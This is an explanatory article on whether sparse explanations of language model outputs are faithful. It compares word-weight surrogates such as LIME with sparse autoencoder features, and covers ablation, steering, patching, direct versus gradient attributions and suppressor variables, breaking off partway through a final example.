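# Faithfulness of sparse feature-based explanations of language model decisions

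## What sparse feature-based explanations are and what faithfulness means

A sparse feature-based explanation accounts for one output of a language model with a small number of features, each with a signed score for how much it raised or lowered the output. People use these explanations to check whether a model decides for acceptable reasons. The check works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that its scores reflect what produces the output, and an explanation can look sensible without being faithful.

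Consider a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It receives "Slow in places, but superb and deeply moving" and labels the review positive. Its score for "positive" exceeds its score for "negative" by 2.4. Two short explanations of that 2.4 might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Word | Weight | SAE feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +1.9 | strong praise | +1.6 |
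| moving | +0.7 | emotional impact | +0.9 |
| slow | −0.6 | complaint about pacing | −0.5 |

The words are discrete input features, parts of the text that are either present or masked. Their weights come from a regression on copies of the review with some words missing. The entries on the right are dictionary features, patterns that a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), found in the model's internal state. Their contributions come from calculations inside the model. Each list adds up to 2.0, and the remaining 0.4 of the score comes from everything the list omits.

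Such a list can be useful. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that produces such lists, and tried it on a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's list for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

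### From text to a score

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examines one layer of a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, where each token's vector has 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest one. The 2.4 in the film example is a logit difference, calculated as the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative".

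A sparse linear explanation approximates that score with a formula short enough to read:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K

Each x is the value of a feature (for a word, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is masked), and each w is a weight. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the squared differences between the formula's output and the observed scores. The sparsity limit K caps the number of features with nonzero weights, because people can't take in hundreds at once.

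Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a sparse linear model is a sum, so a reader can see immediately how changing or removing a feature affects the result. With a deep network, someone has to run the model again with a word such as "superb" removed to learn how the result changes.

### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

Words are crude units of explanation, and individual neurons inside the model (each one number in an activation vector) are often hard to interpret too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

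Making the model itself sparser did not stop neurons from responding to several features. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a toy example in which one neuron either fires or stays silent, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features.

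*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reports one famous exception. A single unit in a model trained only to predict text tracked whether a review was favourable. A classifier that read only this unit got 7.70% of IMDB film reviews wrong. Using the model's full representation lowered the error by only 0.58 percentage points.

An SAE leaves the model alone and re-describes its activations afterwards. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, write it in two lines:

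z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (upper line) multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a function σ that leaves most entries at zero. The result, z, usually has far more entries than h. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of h, written ĥ, from the few nonzero entries. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. A dictionary feature is one such direction together with its entry in z, which is called the feature's activation. In the news classifier of Kerrigan and colleagues, h has 768 entries and the SAE has 6,144 features, of which only 8 are active on any one token.

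Training shrinks the squared distance between h and ĥ. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that sparsity comes either from a penalty on the size of the entries in z or from a rule that keeps only the K largest. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the features fail to rebuild. It complicates any explanation because the model may rely on part of it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) handles this problem by adding the error back unchanged, so that the model with its SAEs inserted gives the same outputs as the original. The SAEs in that work have 425,984 features across 26 layers.

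This standard training does not use the model's output. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a feature's effects on the output as a later check of the feature's quality. Later layers may discard a direction that the SAE needs for a good reconstruction. The SAE also does not name its features. A person or another language model would have to guess a name like "strong praise" from the texts on which the feature is most active.

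### Fidelity, plausibility and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs. To measure it for the word list, one can mask different words, add up the weights of the remaining words, and compare the sum with the model's new score. For dictionary features, Le Bail and colleagues measure something related by replacing h with ĥ and counting how often the label stays the same.

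Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would not reflect how the model decides. The paper also rules out human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because raters don't know how the model works and would not need the explanation if they did.

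High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness either. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with an example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. The model answers 1 when x₂ is at least zero. The surrogate, a simpler model offered as the explanation, answers 1 when x₁ is at least zero. The two agree on every case the data can contain, so fidelity is perfect, but the surrogate uses an input that the model does not use. More data of the same kind would not reveal this, but moving x₂ across zero while holding x₁ fixed would.

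The same thing happens with realistic data. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then an explanation that left both out and matched 98.2% of the model's predictions. Of the law students who saw the explanation, 88% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model's own rules. The study had 41 participants across four conditions, so each percentage is based on about ten people, but the gap is very wide. An explanation can also cite a feature the model doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that a surrogate may cite race to reproduce a reoffending model that uses only age and criminal history, because all three are correlated.

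A faithful explanation of a model also doesn't show whether the model's predictions are accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely matched a network but, in several cases, predicted the real data worse than a plain linear model trained directly on that data.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) holds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Researchers can inspect every number in an open model, but they can't read the full computation. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, which is why Mucsányi and colleagues think that no much simpler account can be perfectly sound, and why Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Explanations also depend heavily on the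 method used. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a sentiment example in which several explanation methods ranked the words of one text with an average rank correlation of 0.01, which is practically no agreement.

### Removing, amplifying and transplanting a feature

The two-input example suggests a remedy, which is to change one thing inside the model, hold the rest fixed, and measure how much the output changes. That change in output is the intervention effect. Researchers mostly intervene in three ways.

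**Ablation** sets a feature's activation to zero, rebuilds the activation vector and runs the remaining layers. In the film review example, if ablating "strong praise" lowers the logit difference from 2.4 to about 0.8, the +1.6 in the list is accurate. If the difference falls only to 2.3, the list overstates the feature's effect, even if the explanation sounds plausible. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) ablates features one at a time and compares all the logits before and after.

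A small ablation effect is harder to interpret than a large one. Le Bail and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, on IMDB reviews and described its activations with at most 20 features from an ordinary SAE. The reconstruction preserved 99.42% of the labels. On average, though, ablating a single feature flipped the label in only 0.24% of the reviews where that feature was active. Ablating one feature at a time can't show whether the model barely used these features individually or whether the others compensated for the missing one.

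**Steering** amplifies a feature, or adds a multiple of its direction to the activations. Peng and colleagues cite the best-known case, in which Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature and the chatbot worked the bridge into its answers. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2 small with a sentiment direction they had found without an SAE. They gave the model the opening of a glowing film review. As they pushed its activations further towards negative sentiment, the continuations grew steadily more hostile but stayed mostly coherent. They were still wary of steering, because a strong push can take activations outside the range the model normally produces.

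**Patching** avoids part of that problem by using a value the model itself produced on another prompt, although that value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the sentence. For example, a researcher runs the model on "This movie was great" and on "This movie was terrible", copies the value along one direction from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match. Tigges and colleagues did this in a single layer of Pythia-1.4B with 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews. Patching along their best direction flipped the answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

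### Information, use and sign

A signed number invites a reader to believe several things at once, and the evidence for each is different.

Observation is enough to determine whether a feature carries information about the answer. Kerrigan and colleagues rank features by how often the texts that activate them receive a given label. One feature that responds to sports statistics is closely associated with the label "Sports". A regression on feature activations gives the same type of evidence.

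*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that activation alone cannot show that a model uses a feature, and that a causal claim needs an intervention. Patching results from Tigges and colleagues illustrate the difference between encoding a distinction and using it. A direction they had fitted to tell positive from negative words flipped only 16.8% of the answers, while a direction optimised for the effect of patching itself flipped 53.5%. For SAEs, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares fitted coefficients with steering effects for the directions with the largest coefficients, and finds that they had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the comparison.

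A feature's effect on a score may change sign from one input to another. For example, a feature for surprise could raise the score of a "surprisingly good" film and lower that of a "surprisingly dull" one. The model uses the feature in both cases, but no single signed number describes its effect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) treats the consistency of a steering effect's direction across contexts as a measurable property called stability.

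Measurements of a feature's effect can also get the sign wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched learned features to known ones in a small test model, using a similarity score that ignores sign, so a feature and its exact opposite counted as equally good matches. The first version of the steering code always pushed in the positive direction. For a feature that pointed the other way, it recorded an effect of exactly 0.0, because the push moved the output into a range that the network sets to zero.

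## What a signed number means for an input feature and for a dictionary feature

The word list and the feature list for the film review look alike, but they come from different formulas. The word list comes from a formula for the model's output:

f(x) ≈ w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

Here f(x) is the score, xⱼ marks whether word j is present, and wⱼ is its fitted weight. The feature list starts from the formula that an SAE's decoder uses to rebuild the activation vector h:

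h ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, dⱼ is its direction and b is a constant vector. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used sums of this kind to describe the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

Both formulas are weighted sums, but only the word formula includes the score, so its weights are in the score's units. If the formula is accurate, a weight of +1.9 for "superb" means that the logit difference is 1.9 higher with the word than without it. In the dictionary formula, zⱼ is only the amount of direction dⱼ used to rebuild h. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, zⱼ can't be negative, so it can't by itself count against an answer. The "complaint about pacing" feature might have an activation of 4 on the film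 review, and would have the same activation whether a researcher wanted to explain the model's verdict on the film or its choice of the next word.

To get a signed number, the researcher first has to choose an output score, F. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet an unfinished text in which John says he wants to be alone, and explained the logit for "sad" minus the logit for "happy" as the next word. For a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, they explained the logit for "Sacramento" minus the logit for "Albany". When they used other comparison words, they sometimes found features that related broadly to trivia questions or geography and had no obvious link to the answer.

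The researcher also has to choose a readout, a rule that turns the vector zⱼdⱼ into an amount of F. Three readouts are in common use.

### Direct contribution, gradient attribution and ablation

The layers of a language model add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. Whatever a feature contributes to this vector therefore travels on to the final step, where the model computes its logits. That step multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If u stands for these weights (for a logit difference, the weights for one answer minus those for the other), the direct contribution of feature j is

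zⱼ (u · dⱼ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Just before the final step, the model rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector. To give each part of the vector its own additive share of the logit, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, fix this factor at its value in the original run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same approximation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, rescale each feature's direction separately, and note that readers may question this modelling choice.

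A feature's direct contribution excludes its effects through later layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that measuring these indirect effects requires another method, such as an intervention.

Gradient attribution replaces u with the gradient ∇F, a list of slopes that give the rate at which F changes as each entry of h changes:

zⱼ (dⱼ · ∇F)

The slopes include the effects of all later layers, but only for very small changes. A single backward pass, which works through the model from output to input, computes the slopes for every feature.

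The third readout is the change on ablation:

F(h) − F(h − zⱼdⱼ)

Ablation compares the score with the feature to the score without it, which requires a separate run of the later layers for each feature. A positive number means that the feature's presence raised the score. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses every sign. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* does this and also starts from the SAE's reconstruction of h instead of h itself, to keep the reconstruction error separate from the effect of removing the feature.

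All three readouts agree if the rest of the model is linear, so that F(h) = u · h + c for some constant c. Then ∇F = u everywhere, and subtracting zⱼdⱼ lowers F by exactly zⱼ(u · dⱼ). The readouts also agree if a researcher freezes the rescaling factor and the outputs of all later layers at their original values, because this leaves only the direct path to the logits.

Freezing fewer parts gives something in between. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a modified model in which the direct effect of one feature on another, or on a logit, is linear and exact. These effects exclude any change a feature makes to attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.

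In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compare five methods of scoring input features, including multiplying the gradient by the input and removing one feature at a time. They prove that the scores from all five correctly predict the effect of removing any group of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods are equivalent. In their tests, a shallow network for classifying IMDB reviews was close to linear, with each word contributing almost independently of its context.

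### A worked example

Suppose that two features are active, with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, and that the score is

F = 0.5z₁ − z₂ − 2 ReLU(z₁ − 2)

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The terms 0.5z₁ and −z₂ are the features' direct contributions to the score. The last term represents a later layer that has no effect until z₁ exceeds 2 and then lowers the score. With both features present, F = 1.5 − 1 − 2 = −1.5.

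The direct contribution of feature 1 is 3 × 0.5 = +1.5. The slope of F at z₁ = 3 is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the gradient attribution is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. Without feature 1 the score would be −1, so its presence changes the score by −0.5.

| Readout | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | +1.5 | −1 | How much does the feature add to the score if later layers do not respond to it? |
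| Gradient attribution | −4.5 | −1 | How fast does the score change as the feature gets slightly stronger, scaled up to its full activation? |
| Change on ablation | −0.5 | −1 | How does the score differ from what it would be with the feature at zero? |

Feature 2 gets the same number three times because F is linear in z₂. For feature 1, the three numbers differ, and each is correct only for its own question. Someone who took the +1.5 to mean that feature 1 supported the answer would expect removing it to lower the score by 1.5, but removing it would raise the score by 0.5.

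The gradient is the right guide for steering the model slightly. Raising z₁ from 3 to 3.1 changes the score by −0.15, which is the slope times 0.1. The direct contribution helps locate an effect. Feature 1 adds 1.5 directly but lowers the score by 0.5 overall, so its effect through the later layer must be −2.

The gradient attribution is so large because the slope at z₁ = 3 is not representative of the slope between 0 and 3. Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of removing a feature equals its value times the average slope between zero and that value. Here the slope is 0.5 over the first two thirds of the interval and −1.5 over the last third, so the average is −1/6 and the effect is 3 × (−1/6) = −0.5. If z₁ were 1.5, the later layer would do nothing and all three readouts would give +0.75.

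### How far the readouts diverge in real models

Direct contributions and ablation effects can differ widely. McGrath and colleagues compared them for whole layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, on factual prompts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct contribution, and outside the late layers the two measures were poorly correlated. The researchers had expected the ablation effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes its output from the input to later layers. It was smaller because later layers changed their own outputs in ways that offset the removal.

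*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports a similar gap for individual parts of a Chinchilla model answering multiple-choice questions. Across the 45 parts with the highest direct effects, the total effect was only loosely related to the direct effect. The top two had much smaller total effects than direct ones, while one attention head had a large total effect that came mostly through other heads it influenced. The paper also notes that indirect effects could cancel a direct effect or reverse its sign, as happens to feature 1 in the worked example.

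A feature's gradient attribution predicts its ablation effect better than its activation does. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81 between attribution and ablation effect across SAE features, compared with 0.12 between activation and ablation effect. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the ten features with the largest ablation effects included eight of the ten with the highest attributions but only three of the ten most active. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked 70th by activation but had one of the five largest ablation effects. Two hand-picked prompts are weak evidence, but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports a consistent result. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient predicted the correct sign for 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect.

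A correct sign still leaves the size open. In the worked example −4.5 and −0.5 have the same sign, and one is nine times the other. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of a gradient estimate as

½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change made to the activation (for an ablation, −zⱼdⱼ) and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. When the first term is about as large as the estimate, the true effect may have a very different size or the opposite sign. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the later layers. The curvature of the network as a whole was 2 to 66 times that of the altered component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

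Zhang and Wang can calculate this term and add it to the estimate, but the correction assumes that the slopes change smoothly. The worked example breaks that assumption. At z₁ = 3 the second derivative is zero, so the correction would leave the estimate at −4.5 and the accompanying reliability score would not indicate a problem. The correction works better for the smooth activation functions that many language models use, but they leave the additional kinks of SAE encoders to future work.

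Large errors may also be rare enough to check individually. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error. Those were parts of the model, not dictionary features, so it is still worth ablating every feature when the list is short.

Another complication arises when F is the activation of a feature one layer later instead of a logit. Many SAEs keep only the k features with the highest encoder scores, so a small upstream change can replace one selected feature with another. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of such SAEs on small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair, a gradient estimate that held the original selection fixed had a median relative error of 0.739.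 Reapplying the selection rule after the estimated change reduced the error to 0.121.

The more accurate feature activations nevertheless gave worse predictions of the model's output on a grammar task. Features that entered or left the selection made the change look larger in the SAE than it was in the model. A jump in a feature's activation may therefore come partly from the SAE's cutoff.

### Whether the numbers add up

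Readers tend to add up the numbers in a list or compare one entry with the total. Both are valid for the word formula by construction, and for direct contributions once the rescaling factor is fixed. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes the part of a logit that comes from a model's neurons and attention channels as an exact sum of direct contributions.

Even an exact sum can mislead if large positive and negative terms cancel. Across the 18 models that Oskin examined, the contributions against the predicted token were typically about seven times as large as the net total. A single prediction seems to rest on 3,000 to 200,000 components when measured against the sum of absolute values, but on only dozens when measured against the net total. In the film review, likewise, "strong praise" contributes 1.6, which is 80% of the net total of 2.0 but only 53% of the absolute total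 of 3.0.

Ablation effects don't generally sum to the effect of removing all the features together. They do in the worked example, where −0.5 and −1 make −1.5, but only because each term of F involves a single feature. Suppose the later layer responded to both features together, through −2 ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 3). The score would still be −1.5, but removing either feature alone would make this term zero, so each feature's ablation effect would include the full penalty of 2. The effects would be −0.5 for feature 1 and −3 for feature 2, or −3.5 in total, although removing both features changes the score by only 1.5. Ancona and colleagues explain that this happens because one number per feature can't represent interactions between features.

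### Who chose the features, and whether the model computes with them

In an ordinary regression, the analyst knows what each variable is before looking at its weight. The same is true when the features are words, since anyone can check whether "superb" appears in a review. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to use units that people understand, whatever features the model itself uses, but such units may be unable to express the model's reason. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain.

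With a dictionary feature, the analyst gets the number before knowing what the feature represents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that SAE training yields a sparse description of the activations but does not establish that the features correspond to a unique set of concepts. The +1.6 for the feature labelled "strong praise" can be accurate even if the label is wrong.

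A linear model also computes its output from the listed variables. We can't assume this for either kind of explanation of a language model. A language model has no variable for "superb is present". It converts the word into a vector and mixes it with the context. But the word is part of the input, so removing it changes what the model receives. An SAE's feature activations are not part of the model, so changing one affects the output only if someone writes the altered vector back into the model.

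An SAE's sparse description of a model's activations is weak evidence that the model computes with the SAE's features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward (MLP) layers, which the model does compute, are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.

Liu and Deng offer more direct evidence from features whose direction favours a coherent group of output tokens, such as spelling variants of one word. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met their thresholds for this. When they ablated such features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit of the favoured token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar-sized features that did not meet the thresholds. They ran each test on the prompt where the feature was most active,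 so effects on ordinary text may be smaller.

The model's output therefore responds to some of these directions as their weights predict. For the remaining features, the formula still gives a direct contribution, but they may affect the output mainly in other ways, such as by changing which tokens the model attends to.

### What "absent" means

A word is absent when someone deletes it or replaces it with a neutral token. Either way, the model receives a different text, which may be ungrammatical or mean something else. A dictionary feature is absent when its activation is zero, as nearly all features' activations are on any given token. But setting one feature to zero while the features that usually activate with it stay active can produce a combination that rarely or never occurs in real text.

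*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* also defines mean ablation, which replaces the activation with a fixed reference value, such as its average, instead of zero. This measures how the score differs from what it would be at a typical level of the feature. The paper's ablations cover every token position where the feature is active, whereas Templeton and colleagues ablated features at one position at a time. A feature that is active throughout a review could therefore have a small effect when ablated at any one token but a large effect when ablated at all of them.

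In a linear model, it is easy to adjust for the choice of reference value. If F were 0.5z₁, the effect of z₁ = 3 would be +1.5 relative to a reference of 0, +1 relative to 1 and +0.5 relative to 2, shrinking steadily as the reference approaches the actual value. In the worked example, the corresponding effects are −0.5, −1 and −1.5. They grow in size because a higher reference leaves out more of the range where feature 1 raises the score and keeps the range where it lowers the score. A number for a dictionary feature is therefore hard to interpret without its reference value, and it can't be converted from one reference to another as it could in a linear model.

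### What the formulas leave unexplained

The amount a word list leaves out is on the same scale as the score. In the film example, it is 0.4 out of 2.4, so a reader can immediately judge whether that is a lot.

The dictionary formula leaves out the reconstruction error, a vector whose size researchers usually report as a share of the variance in the activations. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues left at most 35% of the variance unexplained, and the public SAEs that Li measured left between 6% and 22%. Unlike the unexplained variance of a regression, these figures describe h, not the model's output. Suppose h = (10, 1), the SAE rebuilds it as (10, 0), and the final step uses only the second entry, so that u = (0, 1). The SAE has lost about 1% of the vector's squared length but all of its direct contribution to the score.

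Applying a readout to the error as well solves this by giving it a signed score, and some methods include the error in the explanation this way. A feature list also omits the active features that were not selected. If the scores are direct contributions, they also leave out everything that later layers add. A small remainder means a nearly complete explanation only if the error, the unlisted features and any missing later-layer effects have all been measured on the scale of the score.

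### Whether a weight is local or global

A linear model has one weight per variable, and that weight applies to every input. A list of weighted words looks the same but usually applies to one text. LIME fits its weights to altered copies of that text, and the closest copies have the most influence. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. If the model being explained is strongly nonlinear even near that text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

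Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" differently, which matters when comparing papers. Their local score describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, and their global score describes the feature's contribution relative to a baseline. They illustrate this with two investments whose total value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the total if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000. So even in a linear model, weights and contributions can rank the same two features in opposite orders. In the word formula, a word that is present always has the value 1, so its weight and contribution are equal. Dictionary features have graded activations, so a list of them needs to make clear which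 of the two it shows.

For a dictionary feature, the direction dⱼ is the same on every input, and so are the weights u, apart from the rescaling factor. A direct contribution is therefore approximately a fixed weight, u · dⱼ, multiplied by the feature's activation on that input, zⱼ, as in a linear model. Gradient attributions and ablation effects have no such fixed weight. In the worked example, the slope for feature 1 is 0.5 when z₁ is below 2 and −1.5 when it is above 2, and in a real model the slope also depends on the surrounding text.

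The fixed weight is more useful for features in later layers. In a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, a vector added before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the final step, while one added in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. Liu and Deng found a similar trend in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of features that favour a coherent group of output tokens rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. Linear intuition is therefore safest for direct contributions from late layers, because few layers remain to change them.

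## Why a fitted weight can have the wrong size or sign

Regression fits all the weights together so that the whole formula predicts well. The weight on one feature therefore depends on which other features are in the formula and how they vary with it. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight can be interpreted on its own, but features of natural text are usually correlated.

### Suppressor variables

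Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, studied this problem in brain recordings, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of the relevant brain activity. Their simplest example has two measurement channels:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance, such as a heartbeat. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best linear classifier has the weights +1 and −1. The weights are equally large, but x₂ contains no information about s, so a classifier that used only x₂ would do no better than chance. x₂ helps only by cancelling the disturbance in x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

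A suppressor's weight can also be positive and larger than the informative feature's weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel and 0.04 for the second. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A marker in the body reveals a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's baseline level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the baseline, so sex gets a nonzero weight. A clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

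Suppose effusive film reviewers use more praise words whatever they think of a film. A regression that predicts the verdict from "strong praise" and "effusive style" would give "effusive style" a negative weight, even if effusive reviewers like films as much as other reviewers do.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a classifier's weights a filter, because they extract the signal and cancel everything else. They contrast this with the activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each feature. A filter computes an estimate of the signal from the features:

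ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A pattern describes each feature in terms of the estimated signal:

xⱼ = aⱼŝ + noise

With features centred on zero and noise uncorrelated with ŝ, the pattern is the slope from a regression of the feature on the output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In the two-channel example, ŝ equals s. If s and d are independent, then Cov(x₁, s) = Var(s) and Cov(x₂, s) = Cov(d, s) = 0, so a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. The filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). In general, for several signals, the patterns are A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹, where W holds the filters, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and Σŝ is that of the estimated signals. Filters and patterns are proportional only if the features are uncorrelated with one another and the estimated signals are too.

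Making the filter sparse doesn't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero, raised this to 0.65. The patterns calculated from the same classifiers' weights reached 0.96 to 0.99.

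### Faithful to the model, misleading about the world

The weight of −1 on x₂ is still faithful to the model if the model computes x₁ − x₂, because raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by exactly 1. The weight misleads only someone who takes it to mean that x₂ is evidence against s in the world. The pattern's zero for x₂ is correct about the world, but it would mislead someone who took it to mean that the model ignores x₂.

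Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) separate these aims in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* using two versions of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. The interventional version sets features without regard to their correlations, while the observational version accounts for what a known feature implies about the others. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so the interventional version gave it no credit, but the observational version gave it some because it is correlated with the inputs.

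The interventional and observational versions did better at different tasks. On a model of loan defaults, changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest reduced the predicted risk much more than changing those the observational version ranked highest. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational version found more of the 40. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) goes further, calling it a misconception to use observational distributions to attribute a model's output. The interventional version is the relevant one for explaining what drives the output.

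Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the disturbance d changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. They also criticise faithfulness tests that remove a feature and look for a drop in accuracy, because suppressors pass such tests. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive the size of the effect for a linear classifier with correlated noise, where setting the suppressor's weight to zero increases the error.

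But that rise is evidence that the classifier relies on x₂. The objection is strongest against conclusions that go beyond the model's arithmetic. In a hiring model, for example, a nonzero weight on sex could mean that the model favours one sex, or that it is removing the influence of sex from another input. Someone checking whether the model decides for acceptable reasons needs to know which, and can't tell from the weight alone.

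The reply applies only to weights that belong to the model being explained. Researchers often fit a regression that predicts human labels from the activations of dictionary features. If that regression gives "effusive style" a negative weight, the weight is faithful to the regression, but the language model may not weigh the feature negatively.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method for turning LIME-style weights into patterns. It fits the pattern to the output of the local surrogate instead of the true label, because using the label would explain the task and not the model. But a pattern still doesn't measure the effect of changing a feature. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier depends on (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and PatternLocal gives the suppressor x₃ a score of zero, although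 changing x₃ alone generally changes the result.

### Leaving out a feature can reverse a sign

With suppressors, the weight can be right about the model and wrong about the world. A weight can also be wrong about the model, and a short list makes this more likely. Suppose that the model's score is

F = 2x₂ − x₁

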